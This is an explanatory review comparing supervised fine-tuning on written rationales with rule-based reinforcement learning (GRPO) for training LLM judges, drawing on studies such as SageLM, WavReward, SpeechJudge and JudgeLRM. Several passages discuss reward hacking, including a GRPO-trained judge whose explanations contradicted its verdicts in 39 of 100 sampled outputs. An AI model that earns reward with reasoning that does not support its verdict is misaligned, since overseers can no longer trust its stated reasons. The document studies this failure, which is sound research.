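# Fine-tuning LLM judges on written rationales versus rule-based reinforcement learning

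## What is an LLM judge, and what are the two ways to train one?

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use them because many chatbot requests, such as writing a travel blog post, have no single right answer that a program could look up, and human readers are slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of LLM judges and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences in more than 80% of cases, about as often as people agreed with each other.

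GPT-4 could act as a judge with only a prompt, but developers can also train a model specifically to judge, in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce stored examples of good judging, often with written explanations. In rule-based reinforcement learning, the model writes its own judgements, and a fixed formula rewards those whose conclusion matches a stored answer. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning has become the mainstream way to train judges that provide rewards for training other models. Its popularity doesn't establish whether it produces better judges of work that has no checkable answer.

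### Verdict, rationale and reference label

An example from Wang and colleagues shows the parts of a judgement. A user asks for the main causes of the French Revolution. Answer A lists an economic crisis, social inequality, Enlightenment ideas and the cost of France's part in the American Revolution. Answer B gives the weakness of Louis XVI as the main cause. The judge replies that both answers are factually correct, but A has the better structure because it lists several connected causes, so A is better.

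The judge's final score or choice, here A, is the *verdict*. The reasons before it are the *rationale*, which some papers call a critique or an explanation. The *reference label* is the score or preference, from a person or a stronger model, that counts as the right verdict in training. Here the label is also A, so the verdict is right. But the rationale is wrong according to a human annotator, who wrote in a critique of the same pair that B contains historical inaccuracies. The judge had called B factually correct.

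A judge does not have to write a rationale. One of the judges that *JudgeBench* (2024) compares is prompted to give only the preferred answer. Another first writes its own answer to the question, then analyses the two candidates and gives a verdict.

### Scoring one answer or comparing two

The French Revolution judge is *pairwise*, meaning it compares two answers and picks one. A *pointwise* judge scores a single answer. Pairwise judging suits collecting preferences, while *RealMath-Eval* (2026) suggests pointwise scoring for tasks that need an absolute mark, such as grading a student's solution against a rubric.

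Both formats have weaknesses. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers, so ranking eight answers takes 28 pairwise comparisons but only eight pointwise scores. Pairwise judges also show position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 24%. They addressed this by running every comparison in both orders and declaring a winner only if the two verdicts agreed. A pointwise judge scores each answer separately, so order can't affect it, but it can miss small differences or give both answers the same score. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained small judges of both kinds on the same data. On one benchmark, the pointwise judge tied on 9% of pairs, while the pairwise judge changed its verdict on 29% when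 the order was swapped, even after training that rewarded consistency.

Judges have three main uses. They run benchmarks, where their verdicts replace human votes. They also filter training data. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek had an earlier model judge each pair of answers four times with the order shuffled, and kept only pairs with a clear gap in the average score. Finally, they reward other models during reinforcement learning. A judge used this way is called a generative reward model, and the model it rewards is the *policy*. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a common version, in which the judge scores each of the policy's answers against a rubric and the score becomes the reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), training a policy with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as with a pointwise one.

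### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning needs a collection of prompts, each with a target text that the model should learn to write. For a judge, the prompt holds the instructions, the question and the answers, and the target holds the judgement. For the French Revolution pair the target could take either of these forms:

| Method | Target text |
|---|---|
| Label-only fine-tuning | "Better answer: A" |
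| Rationale fine-tuning | "Answer B is inaccurate, because it puts the Revolution down mainly to the weakness of Louis XVI. Answer A gives the causes correctly. Better answer: A" |

Training then makes the target text more probable. If q is the prompt and the target consists of T tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), o₁ to o_T, the loss is

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(oₜ | q, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

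where p is the probability that the judge assigns to each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, and a token with probability 0.1 adds 2.3. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives the same formula with the sign reversed, as a quantity to maximise, and every token in it carries a weight of 1.

Because the loss weights every token equally, rationale fine-tuning mostly trains the judge to write reasons. A one-token verdict after 99 tokens of reasons supplies only one hundredth of the loss terms, whereas in label-only fine-tuning the loss covers just the verdict and the few words around it. The loss measures how likely the judge is to reproduce the reasons in the data, not whether they are sound, so training reinforces a bad rationale as strongly as a good one.

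A rationale can influence the verdict only if it comes first in the target text, because each token depends on the tokens before it. The target text for *UniSRM* (2026), a judge of synthetic speech, gives evidence on each dimension of quality before the final score or preference.

Rationales are scarce because preference datasets typically record only which answer won. *Think-J* (2025) gives this as the reason for using reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning on rationales. Developers who want rationales must pay people to write them or generate them with a model. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) uses the small judge's own rationale when it led to the right verdict, and a teacher model's rationale otherwise.

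### Rule-based reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs no target text. The judge writes its own judgements, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Most of these judges are trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced for mathematics.

1. **Sample a group.** The judge receives one prompt and writes G separate judgements, each with a rationale and a verdict. Each of these is a *rollout*. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question and *DeepSeek-R1* used 16.
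2. **Score each rollout by rule.** A program extracts the verdict and compares it with the reference label. In the simplest scheme a match earns 1 and a mismatch earns 0. *DeepSeek-R1* added a second reward for correct formatting, and some judges have more elaborate formulas, such as the one in Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), *JudgeLRM*, which also takes account of how close the judge's scores are to the reference scores.
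3. **Standardise the rewards.** The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's *advantage*: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation).
4. **Update the judge.** Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage as its weight. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one. The algorithm also limits the size of each step and penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model.

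Suppose that the judge writes eight rollouts for the French Revolution pair, and six choose A. The rewards are six ones and two zeros, with a mean of 0.75. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a short formula for the standard deviation when k of G rollouts are right: √(k(G − k)) / G. Here that is √12 / 8, or 0.433. Each right rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73. The two wrong rollouts get three times the weight of the right ones because they are three times as rare, and the eight advantages add up to zero. Other splits give other weights:

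| Right verdicts out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | none |

Every token of a rollout with the correct verdict gets the +0.58, including the tokens of the rationale. Two rollouts that end in A get the same weight even if one points out B's inaccuracies and the other calls B factually correct. Such a reward is called *outcome-only* because it depends on the verdict and not on the content of the rationale.

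If all eight verdicts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, but Chen and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator, so the result is zero rather than undefined.) The judge then learns nothing from the group, even if some of its rationales were excellent and others nonsense. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) likewise notes that an outcome-only signal doesn't depend on the judge's reasons and disappears once saturated.

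Silent groups are common, and become more common as a judge improves. If the judge is right with probability p on a given prompt, Bay and Yearick show that the chance of a silent group is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, that is 10% when p is 0.75 and 43% when p is 0.9. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains a judge of image quality, 15.75% of the groups had no variation in reward. The *DAPO* algorithm (2025) discards such groups and samples more until the batch is full. *MR-IQA-2* tried it and got slightly better accuracy, but each pass through the data took about 40% longer, and the final system used GRPO instead.

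*DeepSeekMath* also expresses fine-tuning and GRPO in a single formula, in which both adjust the probability of tokens. Fine-tuning uses text from a dataset and gives each token a weight of 1, while GRPO uses text the model has just written, and the weight is the advantage plus a small correction for drift. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a judge reasons that it would never have produced, but it has no way to mark a judgement as wrong. GRPO can make a judge's mistakes less likely, but it can reinforce a right verdict only if one appears in the judge's own rollouts.

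There is some evidence that this limit matters. On two sets of maths problems, *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning made the majority answer over many samples correct more often, but did not raise the chance that at least one sample was right. The training seems to have made good answers more frequent without adding new ones. This finding may not carry over to judges, because it comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model in 2024 that was trained to solve problems. The two methods also differ in how much compute they need. In *SageLM* (2025), which builds a judge of spoken dialogue, GRPO needed more.

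### What "verifiable" means for a judge

Papers often call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term for tasks such as mathematics, where a program checks the policy's answer instead of a reward model scoring it. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, describes the aim as replacing pairwise human preferences with checks that a program can run, such as unit tests for code. When researchers apply RLVR to a judge, they still use such preferences, as the correct answers against which the program checks the judge's verdicts.

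The word "verifiable" can then mean either that the judge's choice matches the label or that the choice is correct. A program can check the match. In arithmetic, with a sound answer key, a match also shows that the answer is correct. For the French Revolution pair, it shows only that the judge agrees with whoever supplied the label.

Nothing in the training loop checks whether the labels are correct. Some come from people, who disagree with each other in up to a fifth of cases by Zheng and colleagues' figures. Others come from a model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* takes its labels from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. For ordinary chat prompts, Whitehouse and colleagues have a model write a distorted version of the user's request and answer that instead, then label that answer as the worse one. They describe this as converting judgement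 into a verifiable task even for subjective prompts. The method is inexpensive and gives the program a label to compare with the judge's verdict, but it assumes that the answer to the distorted request really is worse, and the reward rule cannot detect exceptions.

The rationale also goes unchecked, as the worked example showed. This does less harm in mathematics, where Wang and colleagues found that invalid reasoning very rarely leads to the correct answer. But a pairwise verdict has only two possible values, so a judge can reach the right one for a bad reason or no reason.

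*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in RLVR, distinguishes verifier error, a mistake in applying the standard, from specification error, a fault in the standard itself. A program that matches letters makes almost no verifier errors, but the label can still be wrong, and the reward can still leave out the reasons.

### The benchmarks

Tests of finished judges inherit the ambiguity, since they too compare verdicts with labels. In some of them the label marks a correct answer, and in others it records somebody's preference. Seven datasets and benchmarks recur in the research on judge training:

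- **RewardBench**: prompts with one chosen and one rejected answer, covering chat, reasoning and safety, from *RewardBench* (2024). Models score about 20 points lower on its harder successor, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), *RewardBench 2*.
- **RM-Bench**: a test of whether a judge notices small differences in content and resists differences in style, from *RM-Bench* (2024). Each prompt has three good and three bad answers in matching styles, which makes nine comparisons, as *AdaJudge* (2026) explains.
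- **JudgeBench**: difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, with labels for objective correctness instead of preference.
- **PPE** (Preference Proxy Evaluations): one part with about 10,000 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous models, and another with about 13,000 pairs from tasks with checkable answers.
- **PandaLM**: a test set of about 1,000 comparisons that people labelled as a win, a tie or a loss.
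- **HelpSteer3**: a preference dataset in which human annotators also wrote critiques of the answers, including the one on the French Revolution pair.
- **Arena-Hard**: 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, on which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, as *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes. It measures the policy and takes the judge's verdicts as given.

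## What did the direct comparison on speech judging find?

In *SageLM* (August 2025), Yuan Ge and colleagues at Northeastern University in China compared three ways of training a judge of spoken dialogue: label-only fine-tuning, rationale fine-tuning and GRPO. Rationale fine-tuning scored highest on every measure, and they used it for their finished judge. But the experiment was preliminary, and the rationale-trained judge received more information than the other two.

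### The task and the data

The judge receives a written question and two spoken answers, and decides whether the first answer wins, loses or ties on a given aspect. Four aspects concern the words: helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. The fifth, speech instruction following, concerns the voice. If a user announces a lottery win, for example, an answer in a sad tone should lose even if its words are suitable. A common alternative is to transcribe both answers and give the text to an ordinary LLM judge, but the transcripts omit tone and may contain errors.

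No large collection of speech preferences existed, so Ge and colleagues built one, SpeechFeedback, mostly from text. They started with UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored four model-written answers to each of 64,000 instructions and explained its scores. They removed mathematics, code and multilingual prompts, used seven text-to-speech models to turn the answers into speech, and converted the scores into wins and losses. Because GPT-4 had commented on each answer separately, they used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to rewrite the comments as comparisons. This produced 316,544 training examples, whose labels and rationales both derive from GPT-4's assessments of the written answers rather than the audio.

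Another 4,270 examples train the judge to assess voices. The researchers generated some answers in the requested emotion, gender or cartoon voice (such as SpongeBob or Donald Duck) and others in a wrong one, so they knew which answer should win without relying on a model's opinion. For most of these examples, Qwen2.5-32B then wrote a rationale from the texts and the label, again without hearing the recordings.

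*GSRM* (2026), a later paper, ties a speech judge's reasons more closely to the sound by training the judge to extract acoustic features first and then reason from them. The paper draws on 31,000 expert ratings of how natural speech sounds.

### The results by metric

The comparison used only the four aspects that concern the words, with 4,000 to 24,000 examples per aspect. All three judges trained for one epoch, or one pass through the data. The rationale-trained judge learned from the explanations derived from GPT-4. The GRPO judge wrote its own reasoning and then a score from 1 to 5, and its reward depended mainly on how close that score was to the reference score.

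Ge and colleagues measured how often each judge gave the exact reference score, and how often its win, lose or tie verdict matched the label. They also reported *agreement*, a more lenient measure that gives a full mark for a match, nothing for picking the opposite winner, and half a mark when only the verdict or only the label is a tie.

| Measure | GRPO against label-only fine-tuning | Best of the three |
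|---|---|---|
| Exact score | GRPO better | Rationale fine-tuning |
| Win, lose or tie | About equal | Rationale fine-tuning |
| Agreement | Label-only slightly better | Rationale fine-tuning |

The paper gives more weight to the pairwise measures than to the exact score, which it considers too strict a test because even people struggle to assign precise scores. This choice matters for GRPO, whose advantage over label-only fine-tuning was in score accuracy. GRPO's training rewarded accurate scores but did not directly reward correct comparisons.

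The gaps are hard to measure because these results appear only as lines on small charts. The axis for agreement is marked from 72% to 78%, so the three methods probably differed by a few percentage points.

Another chart, in the conference version of *SageLM* from March 2026, does print numbers. It shows a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, after training on the semantic data (the examples that concern the words):

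| Training | Semantic accuracy | Semantic agreement | Acoustic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 54.5% | 37.8% |
| GRPO | 59.2% | 75.1% | 28.3% |
| Rationale fine-tuning | 70.6% | 82.0% | 30.0% |

Here rationale fine-tuning leads GRPO by 11.4 points in accuracy and 6.9 in agreement. But some of the lead may come from longer training, since fine-tuning ran for three epochs in the main experiments and GRPO for only one. The chart also marks the GRPO result with a dagger that the paper never explains.

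Both methods made the model less accurate at judging voices, which the semantic data doesn't cover. When the researchers continued the fine-tuning with acoustic examples included, acoustic accuracy rose to 93.4% and semantic accuracy barely changed. For judging voices, having the right data mattered far more than the choice of method.

### Explanations that contradict the score

Ge and colleagues also read 100 of the GRPO judge's outputs and found that the explanation contradicted the final score in 39 of them. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly range from 30% to 49%. They attribute the contradictions to the lack of supervision over the reasoning, which is plausible because the reward ignored its content.

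The paper reports that human evaluators found the rationale in line with the result in 90.89% of cases for the finished judge, which was trained on rationales. This doesn't show that rationale fine-tuning cut contradictions from 39% to 9%, because the two figures come from different models and different checks. The GRPO judge came from the preliminary experiment and was trained for one epoch on at most 24,000 examples per aspect. The finished judge was trained for three epochs on a far larger dataset and had a second stage of training on voices. The paper also gives no sample size or instructions for the second check, so "in line with" may not be the exact opposite of "contradicted".

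The most useful comparison would have been to run the same manual check on the rationale-trained judge from the preliminary experiment and on the model before any training. Without the check on the model before training, it isn't clear whether GRPO caused the contradictions or failed to remove existing ones.

The order of the output may also matter. The overview figure in *SageLM* shows the verdict before the explanation, whereas the GRPO judge reasoned before scoring. If the training targets followed the order in the figure, the trained judge's explanation could not have influenced its verdict. That would be hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that rationale fine-tuning makes the model reason toward a conclusion.

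A rationale that agrees with its verdict isn't necessarily good, either. *SpeechCritic* (2026) tested quality separately by comparing rationales that supported the same verdict. Ten Japanese-speaking raters listened to an English recording and two Japanese versions of it, then read two anonymous rationales in random order and chose the better one. Their instructions were to disregard which recording they preferred. In 49 of the 244 comparisons, both rationales supported the same wrong verdict.

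Judges trained with reinforcement learning can still give good explanations. *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (2026) describes a GRPO-trained judge of spoken conversation. Its reasoning scored well above the other models' in both consistency and preference, measured against human experts' judgement.

### The finished judge

The finished judge, also called SageLM, is a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that accepts both text and audio. Its agreement with human labels averaged 82.79% across the four semantic aspects. The best baseline, in which the speech recogniser Whisper transcribed the answers and GPT-4o judged the text, reached 75.37%. Untrained Qwen2.5-Omni, working directly from the audio, reached 56.59%, which is weak because a judge that always answered "tie" would score at least 50% on this measure. When only exact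 verdicts counted, SageLM was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 61.3% for Whisper with GPT-4o.

None of these figures compares training methods. The finished judge was trained on more than 300,000 SpeechFeedback examples, while the baselines were not trained on the dataset at all. The 7.42-point lead over GPT-4o therefore shows that it helps to train a judge for this task and give it audio of the answers. A GRPO judge trained on the same data might also have beaten GPT-4o.

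The advantage extends to real systems. Ge and colleagues had the judge compare answers from two speech models, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, to questions from AlpacaEval, a set of instructions that was not in the training data. The judge agreed with human annotators 87.97% of the time, compared with 69.30% for Whisper with GPT-4o. Part of the gap arose because Whisper badly mistranscribed Kimi-Audio's speech, which led GPT-4o to favour Qwen2.5-Omni. The judge was also fairly resistant to position bias. When the two answers were swapped, it kept its verdict in 84.95% of semantic comparisons and 96.10% of acoustic ones.

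### How well does the design support the conclusion?

Ge and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on rationales is more effective than rule-based reinforcement learning for complex judgement tasks. But the two methods they compared differed in both the algorithm and the information used for training. Label-only fine-tuning and GRPO both used GPT-4's ratings without its reasons, and they performed about equally on pairwise comparison. Rationale fine-tuning used the same loss as label-only fine-tuning but added GPT-4's reasons, and it did better. This suggests that the improvement came from the reasons, not from the choice between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Giving GRPO the same reasons, for example by fine-tuning on them first, would have separated the effect of the reasons from that of the algorithm.

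The labels and rationales both come from GPT-4, which adds to the problem. GPT-4's reasons help to predict its labels, so a judge that has learned those reasons has an advantage on any test GPT-4 labelled. The researchers reduced this risk by having people verify that the test labels matched human preferences. But if they removed cases where people disagreed with GPT-4, the remaining cases would still favour a judge that imitates it.

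The settings may also have held GRPO back:

- **Learning rate.** Both methods used 0.00001, and the paper reports no search for a better value. Other developers who trained speech judges from the same model family with reinforcement learning used smaller ones. *WavReward*, described below, used a tenth of that rate, and *SpeechJudge* used half of it, which was itself a tenth of its own rate for fine-tuning.
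- **Batch size.** Each GRPO update used 32 rollouts, but they came from only four prompts, so one silent group would waste a quarter of the update. At the largest data size, GRPO would have made about 24,000 small updates where fine-tuning made 6,000 with 16 examples each.
- **Starting point.** GRPO began without any fine-tuning, so it had to build on the judgements of untrained Qwen2.5-Omni, which was a poor judge.
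- **Number of runs.** The reported scores average three rounds of inference. That smooths out randomness in the judge's answers, but not the variation between one training run and another.

For these reasons, a gap of a few points from a single configuration is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, though they don't show that GRPO would have won with better settings. The improvement from adding rationales to fine-tuning is better supported, because the judges trained with and without rationales used the same loss function and labels.

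Ge and colleagues also argue that a simple rule-based reward makes a judge prone to reward hacking. The 39% figure gives this some support, since it shows that a judge can earn its reward even when its explanation contradicts its verdict. But reward hacking means gaining reward without getting better at the task, and the paper doesn't measure whether that happened, for example by checking whether reward kept rising while agreement with humans stalled. In the 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO raised semantic agreement from 54.5% to 75.1% on labels that people had checked. That gain must mostly reflect real skill, or at least something that also works on unseen examples.

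Both judges could still have relied partly on shortcuts. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) notes that earlier research had not systematically tested whether speech judges give acoustic cues too much weight as evidence of quality.

### WavReward: a win for reinforcement learning

Three months before *SageLM*, Ji, Liang and colleagues (2025) reported what looks like the opposite result in *WavReward*. Their judge takes the audio of a user's request and a model's reply, and scores the reply from 1 to 5. They built it on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni and trained it with reinforcement learning, using a reward that, like *SageLM*'s, falls along a bell curve as the judge's score moves away from the reference score.

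For the training data, GPT-4 wrote three replies to each request. One had the right content and tone and scored 5, one had the right content but the wrong tone and scored 3, and one had the wrong content and scored 1. Text-to-speech models produced the audio, and five human experts checked and adjusted the results. The researchers also fine-tuned two versions of the model on the scores alone, for the same number of steps. They updated all the parameters in one version and used LoRA for the other, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model fixed.

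The table gives the share of correct scores on three of the tests: replies judged on content, replies to implicit cues such as a tired voice, and 120 recorded conversations with real systems.

| Version of Qwen2.5-Omni | Content | Implicit cues | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.1% | 48.5% | 51.7% |
| Fine-tuned on scores, all parameters | 37.4% | 42.2% | 37.5% |
| Fine-tuned on scores, LoRA | 63.8% | 54.2% | 56.7% |
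| Reinforcement learning, no reasoning | 84.2% | 61.4% | 59.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 90.8% | 74.3% | 80.8% |

Reinforcement learning won by a wide margin. Five experts also compared different judges' scores for the same real conversations, and they preferred the reinforcement-trained judge's scores to the LoRA version's 79% of the time.

But both fine-tuned versions were easy baselines to beat, because they judged content worse than the model did before training. Full fine-tuning halved the model's accuracy. Ji and colleagues suggest that it let the model drift too far from its original abilities because it lacked the drift penalty used in their reinforcement learning.

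More importantly, the comparison did not include a judge fine-tuned on rationales. Both fine-tuned versions learned to give a score without reasons, while the winning judge, trained with reinforcement learning, reasoned before scoring. When the researchers removed that reasoning, its accuracy on real conversations fell from 80.8% to 59.1%. That is only 2.4 points above the LoRA version, or about three conversations out of 120, so nearly all of its advantage on these unfamiliar conversations depended on the reasoning. On content, where the data resembled the training set, the judge kept a 20-point lead without reasoning, so reinforcement learning helped by itself there.

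The two studies therefore conflict less than their main findings suggest. In both, reinforcement learning beat label-only fine-tuning at giving exact scores, as Ge and colleagues note, and the best judge wrote out its reasons. But in *SageLM*, the GRPO judge also reasoned in writing and did no better than label-only fine-tuning on pairwise comparison, so written reasoning was not enough by itself. Only *SageLM* tested rationale fine-tuning against reinforcement learning.

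### Later speech judges

Several later speech judges use both methods in sequence. In *SpeechJudge*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to decide which of two synthetic recordings sounds more natural. They had planned to apply reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, but found the model too weak at following instructions and reasoning, so they fine-tuned it on rationales first. *SageLM* applied GRPO to the same model family without any preparation. The *SpeechJudge* finding gives some reason to doubt *SageLM*'s GRPO result, but doesn't refute it, because Zhang, Wang and colleagues don't report a score for reinforcement learning alone.

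To label the data, 69 people compared 99,000 pairs of recordings for naturalness, with two or three annotators for each pair. They agreed fully on only 51.5% of the pairs, which gives an idea of how subjective naturalness is. After filtering, 42,000 pairs remained for training, and Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote a rationale and a verdict for each. The 25,000 pairs on which its verdict matched the human label became the fine-tuning data. The other 17,000 went to reinforcement learning, where the judge received a reward of 1 for matching the human label and −1 otherwise.

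The test set has 1,000 pairs on which the annotators agreed fully:

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, untrained | 60.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, prompted to reason | 70.5% |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 72.7% |
| Rationale fine-tuning | 75.3% |
| Rationale fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 77.2% |

A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each recording a single score, with no text, and learns to score the preferred recording higher. Its design differs from label-only fine-tuning, but it also learns from labels without reasons, and the judge trained on rationales beat it by 2.6 points. That judge also beat Gemini, which had written the training rationales, probably because human labels were used to remove every rationale that led Gemini to a wrong verdict. In *SageLM*, the training labels and rationales came from the same source, so the labels could not be used to filter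 the rationales in this way.

Reinforcement learning then added 1.9 points, or 19 pairs in the test set. Zhang and colleagues ran it on 17,000 difficult pairs that the fine-tuning had not used, so the gain could come from the extra data as well as from the method. Taking a majority vote over ten outputs raised the fine-tuned judge's accuracy to 77.6%, slightly higher than the reinforcement-trained judge's accuracy with a single output. With voting, the reinforcement-trained judge reached 79.4%.

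*UniSRM* cites *SageLM* on the mismatch between reasons and results, and its developers tried to correct it within reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on rationales, then applied GRPO with a reward that also covers the scores the judge gives in its reasoning for each dimension of quality. They also tested GRPO without that extra reward:

| Task | Rationale fine-tuning only | Then GRPO on the verdict | Then GRPO on verdict and dimensions |
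|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better reading of a text | 60.2% | 60.4% | 65.1% |
| Score the quality of one recording | 39.2% | 37.6% | 39.7% |
| Match a voice to a scene, English | 67.2% | 80.8% | 85.6% |
| Match a voice to a scene, Chinese | 71.0% | 81.4% | 91.3% |
| Choose a reply that fits a conversation | 74.6% | 82.5% | 88.9% |

Rewarding only the verdict brought gains of 8 to 14 points on the last three tasks and almost nothing on the first two. In the last three, the developers had made the worse recording by introducing a definite fault, such as the wrong emotion, speaker or words, whereas the first two required the judge to assess general quality. *WavReward*'s training data contained deliberate faults of the same kind, which may help to explain why reinforcement learning did so well there. Most of *SageLM*'s labels, by contrast, recorded GPT-4's opinion of the wording. This pattern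 is only suggestive, and cleaner labels may account for part of the gains, because people had checked the labels for *UniSRM*'s reinforcement learning stage but not those for its fine-tuning.

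## Where has reinforcement learning beaten fine-tuning?

*SageLM* favoured rationale fine-tuning, but most comparisons outside speech favour reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has produced better judges of essays, summaries, chat answers, and answers about images. There is also a theoretical argument for this. However, several of these studies are weak evidence against rationale fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model had no rationales to learn from or learned to write them only after giving its verdict.

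### The argument from the generation-verification gap

Reinforcement learning often beats methods that fit a model directly to data. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) explains this with the *generation-verification gap*, which means that some answers, such as a finished Sudoku, are much easier to check than to produce.

The result needs explaining because, in theory, reinforcement learning should have no advantage. Suppose developers have a set of human preferences between summaries. An *offline* method adjusts the model directly to make the preferred summaries more probable than the rejected ones. An *online* method first trains a reward model on the same preferences, then has the model write new summaries and learn from the reward model's ratings of them. All the information comes from the original preferences, so the extra steps can lose some of it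 but can't add any. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods produce the same policy (the model that writes the summaries) if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of functions and training optimises both perfectly.

In their experiments, the two routes produced different policies. They trained small language models to summarise posts, using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) for both routes. DPO takes pairs of outputs and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. The offline version used the original human-labelled pairs. The online version sampled 25 new summaries per post, ranked them with the reward model, and used the best and worst as a new pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online model's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher across different amounts of training data.

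Their explanation is that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write, so a fairly simple reward model can capture the preferences from limited data. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are best according to some simple reward model, a much smaller set than all possible policies.

Swamy and colleagues tested this by removing the gap in difficulty between writing and checking in two ways. First, they asked for two-word summaries, which are hardly more difficult to write than to check, and the online advantage shrank to about one point. Then they scored ordinary summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written reference, and the online advantage disappeared. A checker for this score would need the reference text, and a model that had the text could copy it.

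The argument only partly applies to judges. A pairwise verdict is a single choice between two options, so it is closer to a two-word summary than a full one. If a judge gives only a verdict, the gap is no reason to expect reinforcement learning to beat label-only fine-tuning. The argument is stronger when the judge first writes several hundred words of reasoning, because good reasoning is hard to produce and the final letter is trivial to check. Reinforcement learning should help most where the verdict depends on the reasoning.

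An outcome-only reward can teach a judge to reason well only if good reasoning leads to the right verdict more often than bad reasoning does. This is less certain when judging a travel blog post than when judging a maths solution. The equivalence proof assumes that both methods learn from the same information. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's rationales uses information that the labels don't contain, so the proof doesn't establish which method should perform better.

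### JudgeLRM: a larger lead on human labels

Chen and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore, trained JudgeLRM on the JudgeLM dataset, which holds 100,000 comparisons with GPT-4's scores as labels. The judge reasons in writing and then scores each of two answers from 1 to 10. Its reward is the sum of four parts:

| Part | Reward |
|---|---|
| Format | +1 if correct, −0.5 if a score is out of range, −1 for severe errors |
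| Order | +2 if the scores give the same win, loss or tie as the reference scores, −1.5 otherwise |
| Closeness | +1 if both scores are exact, +0.6 if the order is right and the two errors total at most 2 points |
| Margin | +0.2 if the order is right and the scores are at least as far apart as the reference scores |

If GPT-4 scored the two answers 8 and 4, a correctly formatted judgement with the same scores earns a reward of 4.2. Scores of 9 and 4 earn 3.8, and scores of 4 and 8 earn −0.5.

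The researchers also fine-tuned the same Qwen2.5 models on the JudgeLM training set. They tested all the judges on held-out JudgeLM comparisons, labelled by GPT-4, and on PandaLM, labelled by people. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, and the share of PandaLM verdicts that matched the human label.

| Judge | JudgeLM F1 | PandaLM F1 | PandaLM agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
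| 3B, untrained | 71.23 | 51.57 | 68.50% |
| 3B, fine-tuned | 75.05 | 66.10 | 70.57% |
| 3B, reinforcement learning | 84.61 | 72.12 | 77.68% |
| 7B, untrained | 78.28 | 59.81 | 63.96% |
| 7B, fine-tuned | 83.06 | 67.98 | 73.57% |
| 7B, reinforcement learning | 84.73 | 75.05 | 78.28% |

At 7 billion parameters, the judge trained with reinforcement learning led by 1.7 F1 points on JudgeLM, which uses GPT-4's labels, and by 7.1 on PandaLM, which uses human labels. Both judges had learned only from GPT-4's scores, so the one trained with reinforcement learning generalized better to human preferences. It also agreed with the human labels on PandaLM 4.7 percentage points more often, or on about 47 more of the roughly 1,000 comparisons. The 9.6-point F1 gap between the 3B judges on JudgeLM overstates their difference, because they agreed with GPT-4 almost equally often (83.6% and 83.7%) and the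 two F1 scores don't appear to use the same formula.

Much of the lead on human labels depended on the design of the reward. When Chen and colleagues removed the parts of the reward for closeness and margin, the 7B judge's F1 on PandaLM fell to 70.36, only 2.4 points above the fine-tuned judge. The lead would have been much smaller with a plain right-or-wrong reward, which many other judges use.

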